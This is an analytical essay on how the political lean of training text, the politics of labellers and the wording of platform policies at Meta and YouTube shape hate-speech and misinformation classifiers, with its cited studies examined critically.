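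### Why the text isn't a poll

Even a model that copied the balance of its training text exactly wouldn't reflect the balance of public opinion, because one author's words can appear in many documents. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for long passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Other sites had copied the text, so only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

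Censorship further skews the training text by removing opposing views. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, filter Russian-language text for this reason. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian web pages on subjects such as LGBT rights tend to reflect a single official view because of "legal suppression of the alternatives". A model trained on the unfiltered text would learn a majority view created by the state, but filtering makes the model depend on the developers' judgment about what counts as propaganda.

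A small number of publishers supply much of the English-language text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, and found that 1% of its 311,000 websites supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian came first, followed by the Washington Post and the New York Times, though the right-leaning Daily Mail was also in the top ten. Reddit users chose these pages by linking to them, and in 2016, 43% of Reddit users described themselves as liberal and 19% as conservative. These figures are more direct evidence of a left lean than the users' age and sex, but they describe the people who chose the links, not the people who wrote the pages.

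Developers then discard much of what they collect, often with a quality filter like the one OpenAI trained for GPT-3 to keep text resembling Wikipedia, books or pages linked from Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because a school's location reveals much about the community its writers come from. Articles from urban, wealthy and well-educated areas scored higher. So did articles from Democratic-leaning counties, at least before the researchers controlled for other differences between places.

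These effects are modest. An area with 17 percentage points more college graduates had an average score only one point higher, and the measured features of schools and their areas together explained 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered much more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets, so its scores were no guide to accuracy. It seems to give higher scores to writing that resembles professional news, and some communities produce more of that than others.

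Other filters favour different groups of people. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. When the researchers kept only each filter's top-scoring tenth of pages, a filter based on Reddit links kept 43% of game developers' pages, and a common filter for identifying English text kept 32% of pages by people who called themselves Christian. Several quality filters were somewhat more likely to remove pages by people in less prestigious occupations. These results don't show a consistent preference for one party.

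Quality filters may not be the main cause of the left lean. Dolmino 3, which OLMo's developers filtered more heavily, has a slightly lower left-to-right ratio than Dolma 3. RefinedWeb and The Pile, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of the four, have the highest ratios. The comparison is weak because the datasets differ in other ways, but it suggests that the lean already exists in what large publishers and active writers put online. These publishers and writers may produce most of the documents, but they could be a minority of the public.

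### Does the lean reach a trained classifier?

A classifier learns what to flag from labelled posts, but its earlier training affects which posts it treats as alike. For example, a model trained on many arguments about deportation law should be less likely to confuse them with insults that share the phrase "send them back". *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) provides some evidence that models are more familiar with certain parties' language. In most of the languages tested, models predicted some parties' texts less well than others', both before and after chatbot training.

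Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether a political difference in the text would persist after the later training on labels. They took four copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained one further on left-leaning news, one on right-leaning news, one on posts from left-leaning Reddit forums and one on posts from right-leaning forums. The four sets of text were similar in size, and they first removed posts that looked hateful so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing. They then trained every copy to detect hate speech on the same 76,736 labelled posts, with identical settings.

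The partisan text changed the models' expressed opinions, though usually only slightly. On a questionnaire with a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), the largest shift was RoBERTa's move from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. On average, Reddit text moved the social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64. More text and longer training didn't push the model to the extremes.

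After the hate-speech training, the four models were almost equally accurate overall. On a measure that gives equal weight to hateful and acceptable posts, they scored between 88.3% and 88.8%, and the original RoBERTa scored 88.7%. The gaps were wider when the researchers looked separately at hate against different groups:

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
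|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Latino people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their results support the first half of that claim well, since both left-trained models beat both right-trained ones for Black, LGBTQ+ and Latino people, Muslims, Asians and women. The evidence for the second half is weaker. The right-trained models lead for white people, but in one comparison by only 0.1 points. For men, one right-trained model is the best of the four and the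 other is the worst. The 3.2-point gap between them is larger than any gap between a left-trained and a right-trained model in the table. Since models on the same side can differ that much, some of the smaller left–right differences could be chance.

The largest gap for Black people, 1.9 points, means about 19 extra mistakes per thousand posts. That is a lot on a platform with millions of users, but it is a small effect for a deliberate attempt to make the text partisan. The labels were the same for everyone and seem to have overridden most of the difference.

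The accuracy table also combines two kinds of mistake. Accuracy falls both when a model misses an attack on Black people, which exposes them to abuse, and when it wrongly flags a harmless post about them, which silences people. The table sorts posts by the group under attack, not by the writer's politics, so it can't show whether a model wrongly removes more posts from one political side.

### Misinformation and combined models

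Feng and colleagues came closer to that question with a second task, detecting misinformation, because they could sort items by news outlet. The politics of the training text had a larger overall effect here. The original RoBERTa scored 88.8%, the model trained on left-leaning news 88.6% and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts 86.0%. The researchers report that left-trained models were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while right-trained models did the opposite. In one pair of examples, both right-trained models accepted a false item about crime involving Trump, and both left-trained models accepted one involving Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator.

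This is what a political lean in moderation would look like, but the evidence from individual outlets is weak. For the model trained on left-leaning news, the scores for the five right-leaning outlets all match fractions with small denominators. For example, the 96.30% for National Review matches 26 out of 27, and the 82.35% for the Washington Times matches 14 out of 17. The test probably contained only a few dozen items from each of these outlets, so a few different verdicts could change the pattern.

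The researchers also combined the partisan models. On the main hate-speech test, the combination scored 90.2% and the best single partisan model scored 88.8%. On misinformation, the scores were 90.9% and 88.6%. The researchers attribute the gain to the range of political perspectives. However, combining several models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, because their random mistakes partly cancel out. A fair test would compare the partisan group with an equal number of models trained on similar text but with different random starting points. Without that comparison, the gain is a reason to combine models but weak evidence for choosing them by their politics. The overall scores also don't measure whether the combination treats the two sides more equally.

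No one seems to have published a repeat of the whole experiment, from partisan text to moderation decisions, with a current model. The closest tests use political persona prompts. *SubData* (2024) used them to look for the pattern Feng and colleagues had found. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave political personas to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and found that the personas affected hate-speech detection less than the model's size or the group under attack did. A persona changes a model's instructions but not its training text, so these results can't show whether the text's political lean matters.

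The politics of the training text could matter less in current models, because a small amount of partisan text adds little to everything else they have learned. It could also matter more, because a policy-reading model may get no labelled examples of the rule it has to apply, whereas each copy of RoBERTa was trained on tens of thousands of labelled posts before it judged anything. Without examples, the model would have to rely on its earlier training to interpret "degrading". The 2023 result is good evidence about classifiers trained with plenty of labels, but much weaker evidence about these newer systems.

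### When one side supplies the acceptable examples

Developers also choose which posts to have labelled, and this choice can bring in politics before labelling starts. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets, so a random sample would be mostly harmless. Researchers therefore often collect posts by searching for keywords and heated political topics, and a classifier trained on those posts can learn to treat a word itself as a sign of abuse.

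Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, deliberately introduced political bias into training data. They started with 15,567 German tweets, 5,147 of them labelled "offensive". They kept the offensive tweets and made three versions of the dataset by replacing the acceptable ones with tweets from a left-wing network, a right-wing network or a politically neutral sample, matching the mix of topics. They then trained a small classifier from scratch on each version. The neutral classifier had an F1 score of 84.8, the left-wing one 83.1 and the right-wing one 78.7. F1 is a measure out of 100 that combines the share of offensive tweets a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

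Two tweets illustrate what went wrong. One, labelled "offensive", mocked "Gutmenschen" (do-gooders), a term the German right often uses as an insult. The left-wing and neutral classifiers gave it offensiveness scores of 0.54 and 0.53, but the right-wing classifier, whose training data contained the word more often in acceptable tweets, gave it 0.09. The other, labelled "acceptable", said that Angela Merkel would be long gone if Germans could elect their chancellor directly. The left-wing classifier scored it 0.96, the neutral one 0.35 and the right-wing one 0.10. The researchers suggest that the German word for "chancellor" contributed to the high score because it never appeared in the acceptable tweets used to train the left-wing classifier.

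The F1 scores are harder to interpret. Nobody had checked whether the replacement tweets were offensive. Wich and colleagues assumed that they were acceptable to the network they came from because they were still online, but a network can tolerate hate speech. If the right-wing set contained more of it, the right-wing classifier would have learned from more wrong labels. They also concede that right-wing hate may be overrepresented among the offensive tweets. Right-wing vocabulary would then appear in both classes, making them harder to separate even if the right-wing replacements were harmless.

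Wich and colleagues tested each classifier on the same offensive tweets but took the acceptable tweets from that classifier's own political set, so the three scores come from three different tests. The right-wing classifier may have scored lower partly because its test was harder. The researchers argue that sharing the offensive tweets and matching the topics makes the comparison fair, but neither step gives the classifiers a common test. The experiment makes it plausible that one-sided examples can change which political language a classifier treats as normal. It can't show that right-wing data do more damage than left-wing data, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They say a better study would have people of different political views label the data, though they expected this to be very difficult to organise.

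## Who the labellers are and how their politics affects labels

American crowdworkers, who label many of the datasets behind English-language classifiers, usually lean Democratic. Their politics affects their labels, but neither side flags more of every kind of post. Liberals are more likely to see racism in anti-Black posts, while conservatives are more offended by swearing. In one experiment, right-leaning workers flagged more tweets as misogynistic than left-leaning workers did. A mostly Democratic pool could therefore make a classifier stricter on one kind of post and more lenient on another.

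### Who does the labelling

Researchers often hire labellers through crowd platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do small online tasks for small payments. Whoever posts a task decides who may take it and can refuse to pay for work that seems poor. In their study of misogynistic tweets, *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) accepted only workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate above 95%. Rules like these favour experienced workers who have learned what researchers want.

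Platforms also rely on employees, contractors and volunteers to judge posts, and these judgments can become training labels. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) points out that Reddit's volunteer moderators may appoint themselves, while Wikipedia's go through a partly democratic process.

Academic datasets can depend on very few people. Two women, one liberal and one conservative, labelled the Brazilian posts in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), and both had postgraduate training. University staff and students labelled the comments in *ToxiREX* (2026), and the politics they stated were mostly liberal or left-wing.

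Most published figures on labellers' politics come from MTurk. Its American workers tend to be slightly younger and better educated than the public, with lower incomes, according to research reviewed in *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018). They also lean Democratic, while the American public is much more evenly divided. Of about 600 workers in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), 47% favoured the Democrats and 22.5% the Republicans. The shares were 46% and 28% in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), and 58% and 31% in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), which also counted people who only leaned towards a party.

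A pool of labellers can be less one-sided on a particular issue than its party balance suggests. The 600 workers favoured the Democrats by 25 percentage points but opposed a wall on the southern border by only 16.

Not every pool of labellers leans left. Of the 109 workers who labelled the misogynistic tweets, 47 leaned right, 39 leaned left and 23 were in the centre. Some researchers, however, have deliberately picked liberal crowdworkers to label hate speech, as Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) note in *Annotators with Attitudes*. Labellers' politics can differ from one job to the next, so a developer won't know them without asking.

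### How far the parties agree

For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues paid MTurk workers to judge comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, and asked them about their politics. In a pilot with 117 workers, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. For the main study, the researchers reserved places so that 20 people judged each comment, including at least six from each group. That pool was 35% Democratic, 35% Republican and 30% independent.

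The workers rated how offensive they found 2,310 comments, of which 600 mentioned guns, 600 mentioned abortion and the rest covered politics in general. The researchers took the majority verdict within each group and compared the groups using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two groups agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. If two groups each find 30% of comments offensive, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.43.

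| Groups compared | General politics | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

Even on general politics, agreement between any two groups was no higher than 0.43. On abortion, independents and Republicans still agreed to some extent, but Democrats agreed with neither group much beyond chance. On guns, no two groups agreed much beyond chance.

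Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that the "correct" labels on such topics depend heavily on who gives them. But politics may not explain all of the disagreement. If Democrats and Republicans took offence at opposite comments about guns, kappa would be well below zero. A kappa near zero means their verdicts were unrelated, which hurried labelling could also cause.

Small panels reduce agreement too. If 60% of a party's members would find a comment offensive, two random panels of seven members would reach different majority verdicts 41% of the time. Without a kappa for two panels from the same party, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from politics.

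The comments were also harder to judge than usual. The researchers chose about a third of the general ones because existing classifiers were almost evenly split on them. In their much larger sample, the classifiers were that split on only about a tenth of the comments.

The workers also wanted to remove far fewer comments than they found offensive. Of the general comments that offended them, Democrats and Republicans would each have removed 23% and independents 17%. Republicans were slightly stricter than Democrats on guns (26% against 23%) and slightly less strict on abortion (21% against 23%). A platform that trained a classifier on the question "Is this offensive?" and removed whatever it flagged would remove far more comments than any of the three groups wanted.

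### Guessing what offends the other side

The workers also guessed what would offend members of the other two groups. Democrats' and independents' guesses about Republicans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.49, which is higher than the agreement between any two groups about their own reactions. The guesses matched Republicans' actual reactions less well, with a kappa of 0.37 for Democrats and 0.35 for independents.

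Trying to take Republicans' perspective barely helped Democrats, whose own reactions matched those of Republicans (0.34) almost as well as their guesses did. Independents' own reactions matched those of Republicans better (0.39) than their guesses did. Republicans were hardly better at guessing what offends Democrats (0.38), although Weerasooriya and colleagues call Republicans the least understood group.

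On abortion, Republicans' and independents' guesses about what would offend Democrats matched Democrats' actual reactions no better than chance. Yet the two groups' guesses agreed with each other at 0.57, the highest figure for any pair. Developers often treat agreement between labellers as a sign of good data. If they had done so here, they would have missed that both groups were wrong about the people they were supposed to represent.

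### Nine classifiers trained on different people's labels

The same researchers ran nine classifiers, each trained on a different human-labelled dataset, on three million of the YouTube comments. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. Kappa was 0.27 for comments on CNN's videos, 0.25 for Fox News and 0.22 for MSNBC. Only 0.03% of the comments were flagged by all nine classifiers, while about 17.5% were flagged by exactly one. Whether a platform removed a comment in that second group would depend on which classifier it used.

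Differences between labellers can't explain all of the low agreement, because the datasets also came from several platforms and covered different offences, from hate speech to aggression. The share of offensive examples in the eight datasets that the researchers used to train their own classifiers ranged from 9% to 83%, and a classifier trained mostly on offensive posts will tend to flag more. The low agreement shows how much the dataset as a whole matters, without separating out the effect of its labellers.

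The majority verdict of the nine classifiers matched Republicans' reactions (0.23) slightly better than those of Democrats (0.19) or independents (0.17). If the people who labelled these datasets leaned Democratic, as crowdworkers usually do, that didn't bring the classifiers closer to Democrats. Swearing may be part of the reason, because classifiers often rely on swearwords and Republicans found 94% of the general comments containing "fuck" offensive, compared with 88% for Democrats.

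### Which attitudes go with which labels

Sap and colleagues looked separately at three kinds of post: anti-Black posts, posts with swearwords, and posts in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans. In their first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The posts with swearwords and the posts in African American English used in that study were harmless.

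More conservative participants rated the anti-Black posts, which contained no slurs, as less racist (correlation −0.44). One post began "Where is white history month?" Specific beliefs predicted the ratings better than politics did. The correlation was −0.57 for a scale of racist beliefs, which includes denying that racial inequality exists, and −0.47 for the belief that even offensive speech should be unrestricted. Two conservatives who disagree about race or free speech may therefore label these posts differently.

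The pattern reversed for posts with swearing, which conservatives found more offensive. The correlation was only 0.17, though it was higher (0.25) for people who value tradition and obedience. Politics made almost no difference to the ratings of African American English in this study.

The second study was closer to ordinary labelling. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rating each post. This time conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Raters with more racist beliefs still tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the researchers no longer found a significant link between those ratings and politics. The strong link in the first study may be partly due to its five hand-picked anti-Black posts, or the second study may have had too few raters to detect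 a link.

The researchers then compared scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity tool, with the ratings of different groups of people. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people with strong racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people with weak ones. On African American English, its scores matched the ratings of people who value tradition, or who believe there is one correct way to use English, better than those of other people.

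Sap and colleagues call this comparison a pilot, and the difference between 0.29 and 0.17 narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as raters with racist beliefs do. But a correlation can't show underestimation, because two sets of scores can rise and fall together even if one is much lower than the other.

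### Why right-leaning workers flagged more misogyny

Hettiachchi and colleagues used 140 tweets directed at seven public figures. Three of the researchers, including an expert on anti-discrimination law, had labelled 50 of the tweets as hate speech. Each crowdworker first judged 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then labelled 15 others as one of five kinds of hate speech or "not hate speech". Right-leaning workers flagged 41.5% of the tweets in the first round and left-leaning workers 28.9%. In the second round, the figures were 68.1% and 45.4%.

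Flagging more tweets didn't bring the right-leaning workers closer to the experts. In the first round, right-leaning workers agreed with the experts on 63% of tweets, left-leaning workers on 70%, and those in the centre on 58%. A worker who flagged nothing would have agreed with the experts on about 64%. The experts may have had political leanings too, and the researchers acknowledge that expert labels aren't the ground truth.

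One possible explanation is a protective attitude towards women. Workers who scored high on benevolent sexism, roughly the view that women are delicate and need men's protection, flagged more tweets in both rounds. This attitude could have led some conservatives to see hate speech where others saw ordinary rudeness.

Carelessness is another possible explanation. Someone who clicked at random would flag half the tweets in the first round and five-sixths in the second, where five of the six options counted as hate speech. If the right-leaning and centrist groups included more careless workers, they would flag more tweets and agree less with the experts, as they did in both rounds. The researchers excluded nine people who failed attention checks, but two checks won't catch every careless worker.

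The form of the question may have mattered as much as politics. By the researchers' count, workers flagged 36% of tweets in the yes-or-no round and 59% in the second round. For tweets the experts considered acceptable, the share rose from 28% to 50%. Careless clicking could explain some of the rise, and so could the order of the rounds, since everyone did the yes-or-no round first.

Other studies give a mixed picture:

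- Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had 34 MTurk workers label posts about the 2024 US election and concluded that political ideology and affiliation were among the traits that shaped their labels. With so few workers, a handful of unusual people could account for much of a difference between groups. The researchers' definition of hate speech also included false statements that damage someone's reputation, which is broader than most.
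- Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed 135,556 labels from 8,472 MTurk workers and found many differences between groups, most of them mild. Older and religious workers tended to flag more hate speech than others, and young adults and atheists less. Age and religion are related to party in the United States, so some apparent effects of politics may come from them.
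- Schöpke‐Gonzalez, Kim and Hemphill (2025), in *Embracing Training Dataset Bias for Automated Harmful Detection*, had 2,180 Americans judge 101 comments. Religious and party affiliation affected labels more than political ideology did, and ideology more than traits such as age, gender and race. The ranking treats religion and party as one category, so it doesn't show how much party matters alone.

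Workers don't always label according to their own views. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other MTurk workers, and most put the task's instructions first, partly because they feared losing their pay. One said that posts meeting a researcher's definition of hate speech weren't always hate speech, "but uh, you follow the rules". Another would rely on personal judgment only if the task gave no definition. Sap and colleagues asked for people's own perceptions and didn't define toxicity, so their results probably show a larger effect of beliefs than a job with detailed rules would.

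### Do different labellers produce different classifiers?

Binns and colleagues tested how the group that labels the training data affects a classifier, but they compared men and women, not political groups. Their dataset contained Wikipedia discussion comments, each rated for toxicity by ten crowdworkers. Of the workers, 55.6% said they were men and 28.6% said they were women. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested them all against each group's ratings of comments left out of training.

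| Classifier trained on | Toxic comments caught, judged by men | Toxic comments caught, judged by women |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

Changing who judged the results made a difference of four percentage points, compared with one for changing who labelled the training data. Even the classifiers trained on women's ratings matched men's judgments better than women's. The women agreed with one another slightly less than the men did, which may have made their combined judgments harder to predict.

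The small effect of the training labels isn't surprising, because men and women rated the comments almost alike. Political groups' ratings sometimes differ much more. The classifiers also relied on counts of words and word pairs, so they could have missed subtler differences. Still, the experiment shows that an unbalanced pool of labellers needn't produce a noticeably biased classifier.

### What the parties agree on

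When researchers ask Americans directly what platforms should remove, the parties look less divided. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,357 people matched to the US population on age, education, party and other traits. Each participant read four descriptions of a user who had posted about a racial or ethnic group, and decided whether to remove the posts. The researchers randomly varied the group under attack, the user's party and position in society, and the severity of the language, from criticism to incitement.

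Democrats and Republicans mostly had the same priorities. Both were more likely to remove posts attacking Black people or Jews than posts attacking white people, and both removed more posts as the language became more severe. Neither party was more lenient towards its own supporters. The main exception was that only Democrats were more likely to remove posts attacking Palestinians than posts attacking white people.

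Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to act against the posts or the user's account, including when the posts attacked white people or came from a Democrat. The gap reached 24.9 points for removing dehumanising posts.

The participants also misjudged each other, much like the workers who guessed what would offend other groups. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts attacking Jews or white people.

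The gap is wider for misinformation. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans false headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Democrats wanted to remove 69% of the headlines and Republicans 34%. Republicans considered removal censorship in 65% of cases and Democrats in 29%.

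Some participants still believed the headlines, but the partisan gap was about as large among those who agreed that they were false. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* also found that party differences persisted among people with accurate beliefs. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from disagreement about whether platforms should remove false content at all.

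Appel and colleagues also found some favouritism, but only among Democrats. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of false headlines that suited Republicans and 64% of those that suited their own side. Republicans wanted to remove 34% of either kind. Democrats were more likely to believe headlines that suited them, which explained part of the difference, but some of it remained when the researchers allowed for this.

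### How the parties can share priorities and still disagree

Two people can agree on how posts rank from mildest to worst and still disagree on how many to remove. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican rank ten posts identically, but the Democrat removes the worst six and the Republican the worst four. They agree on eight of the ten, and kappa is 0.62. That 20-point difference in strictness is near the top of the usual range that Solomon and colleagues found. It would still leave much more agreement than the 0.34 that Weerasooriya and colleagues measured between Democrats and Republicans.

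The rest of the disagreement could come from how labellers interpret actual posts. Solomon and colleagues told participants which group the posts attacked and how severe the language was, but labellers have to judge both themselves. Members of both parties might agree that dehumanising posts should be removed, yet disagree about whether "They come here to live off the rest of us. Send them all back" is dehumanising.

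The two studies also covered different content. The survey asked about attacks on racial and ethnic groups, while the YouTube comments included many attacks on politicians and parties. One comment called for Trump and others to go to prison over the attack on the US Capitol, which Republicans found offensive and independents did not. Individual quirks also average out in a survey, but not in a kappa based on panels of six to eight people.

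A mostly Democratic pool of labellers gives a classifier a political lean only if the difference in strictness between Democrats and other labellers varies with the content, as it did for swearing, anti-Black posts and false headlines. If Democrats were stricter by the same amount about everything, the classifier would remove more posts from both sides.

Balancing the pool may not remove a lean, as in the earlier invented example, and the survey's figures on false headlines give a more realistic case. Suppose a pool contains only Democrats and Republicans, in the pilot's ratio of 66 to 23, and its members judge false headlines as the survey's participants did. On average, 64% of the pool would remove headlines that suit Republicans and 56% would remove those that suit Democrats, so under majority labels both kinds would be removed. In an evenly split pool, the figures would be 54.5% and 49%,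 so only the headlines that suit Republicans would be removed. Balancing the pool narrows the gap in support for removal from about 8 points to 5.5, but it makes the verdicts unequal because only one figure is still above half.

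## How the written policy decides what counts as neutral

Labellers usually answer a question that someone else wrote. If the question comes with detailed rules, they mostly agree with each other, and their labels reflect the views of whoever wrote the rules. If it comes with only a short definition, they rely on their own views. A company can also change the rules overnight, even when public opinion hasn't changed. When Meta rewrote its hate-speech policy in January 2025, it began allowing the sentence "Trans people are mentally ill", which it had previously banned.

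### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which people give their own view of a post, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it.

If ten annotators give their own opinions and split six to four, the split shows how their views differ, and a majority label discards part of that information. If they are applying a rule, a split means that someone has misapplied it or that the rule has a gap, so the developer should correct the labels or rewrite the rule. Röttger and colleagues argue that most researchers had never chosen between collecting opinions and applying a rule. As a result, those researchers' datasets neither surveyed opinion properly nor applied one standard consistently.

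In one experiment, three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, and each group had different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

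If the same number of the 20 labellers had dissented on every post, 73.9% agreement would mean about three dissenters per post, and 93.7% would mean fewer than one.

When labellers had detailed guidelines, nearly all of them agreed, and their verdicts came from the guidelines. That weakens the majority argument, because replacing some of the labellers would change few labels. But labellers disagreed as much when given the short definition as when asked for their opinions, which supports the argument's premise that words such as "hateful" need interpreting. If a platform has only a one-line policy, its labellers have to interpret it themselves, so their politics matter again.

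High agreement among labellers doesn't make their labels neutral, since 20 people who carefully applied a one-sided rule would agree just as much. Guidelines also can't cover every post, and Röttger and colleagues expect labellers to use personal judgment where the guidelines have gaps.

Large platforms mostly use the prescriptive approach. According to Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025), platforms give frontline reviewers little discretion and try to write rules that leave no room for judgment. These rules are much longer than the public policy. The Independent reports that Meta's public policy is only a summary of detailed rules that the company usually keeps secret. Labellers seldom record which rule they applied to a post (*Let Guidelines Guide You*, 2024), so if a classifier later seems biased, its developer may be unable to tell whether the cause is the rule or the labellers'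 reading of it.

### The political choices in a hate-speech policy

A hate-speech policy must first list the groups it protects. Meta's *Hateful conduct* covers attacks based on race, religion, caste, disability, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and a few other traits. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* also covers veterans and victims of major violent events, and TikTok's includes tribe.

A policy can also protect a group only partially, as Meta does by protecting immigrants from only the most severe attacks, such as comparisons with animals. Suppose a post said, "They come here to live off the rest of us. Send them all back." Under Meta's policy before January 2025, it would probably have stayed up if "they" meant immigrants in general. If "they" meant Mexicans, it would probably have come down, because the policy fully protected nationalities, including from calls for expulsion.

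Policy writers must also decide whether to protect majority groups equally. Meta's written policy does, since "race" includes white people and "sex" includes men. But the stereotypes it bans by name are about groups such as Jews, Black people and Dalits, because Meta chose stereotypes historically linked to intimidation or violence. Google's *Dangerous or derogatory content*, a rule for sites that carry its ads, lists some protected traits and also covers any other trait linked to "systemic discrimination or marginalization". That clause can extend protection to more minorities but is unlikely to cover a dominant group.

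A rule that applies equally to everyone can still protect some groups more than others. In a slide deck, Facebook (2018) considered protecting people from only the most severe attacks based on gender. Its data showed that men received more of the most severe attacks and women more of the milder ones, so the company would have removed more attacks on men than on women. That result could be acceptable if neutrality means applying the same rule to everyone, but not if it means protecting everyone equally from abuse.

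None of the three platforms lists political affiliation as a protected characteristic, so insulting Republicans or Democrats doesn't break their hate-speech rules, though it may break others. The rules treat both parties alike, but they can still affect them differently because they protect religion. For example, calling evangelical Christians stupid breaks Meta's rule, but calling liberals stupid doesn't. Which side benefits depends on whom each side's users tend to insult.

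Finally, the writers must decide what speech to exempt as debate. YouTube's exemptions depend mainly on the setting, such as a documentary, a campaign speech or a parliamentary debate. Meta's depend on the topic. Meta allows insults and calls for exclusion in political or religious discussions, and gives transgender rights, immigration and homosexuality as examples. A topic exemption reduces protection for the people whose rights are in dispute. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) notes that users may now target women, immigrants, and gay and transgender people in ways that Meta still prohibits for other groups.

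### One post under three policies

Before January 2025, the post "Trans people are mentally ill" broke Meta's rules, which listed gender identity as a protected characteristic and barred users from generalising that a protected group is mentally ill.

The new text still generally bans claims that protected groups are mentally ill. But it allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", citing political and religious debate and the casual use of words like "weird", so the post can stay. Training materials published in The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) include the post's exact wording and mark it "Allow". They mark "Lesbians are so stupid" for removal, since the exception covers mental illness but not stupidity.

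YouTube bans claims that a protected group is mentally "inferior, deficient, or diseased". Its list of protected groups includes "Sex, Gender, or Sexual Orientation" but doesn't name gender identity. A 2025 edit removed that term, along with an example about calling a protected group's status a mental illness, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube’s removal of “gender identity” from hate speech rules* (2025). Under the earlier wording, YouTube took down a video of a Heritage Foundation event at which speakers called being trans a mental illness, Media Matters reported. Whether the policy still bans that claim depends on whether "gender" includes gender identity. Meta's exception also uses the word "gender", which there clearly includes trans people.

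Changing only the group in the sentence shows how narrow Meta's exception is:

| Post | Meta before January 2025 | Meta since | YouTube in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans people are mentally ill | Comes down | Stays | Depends on the meaning of "gender" |
| Gay people are mentally ill | Comes down | Stays | Comes down |
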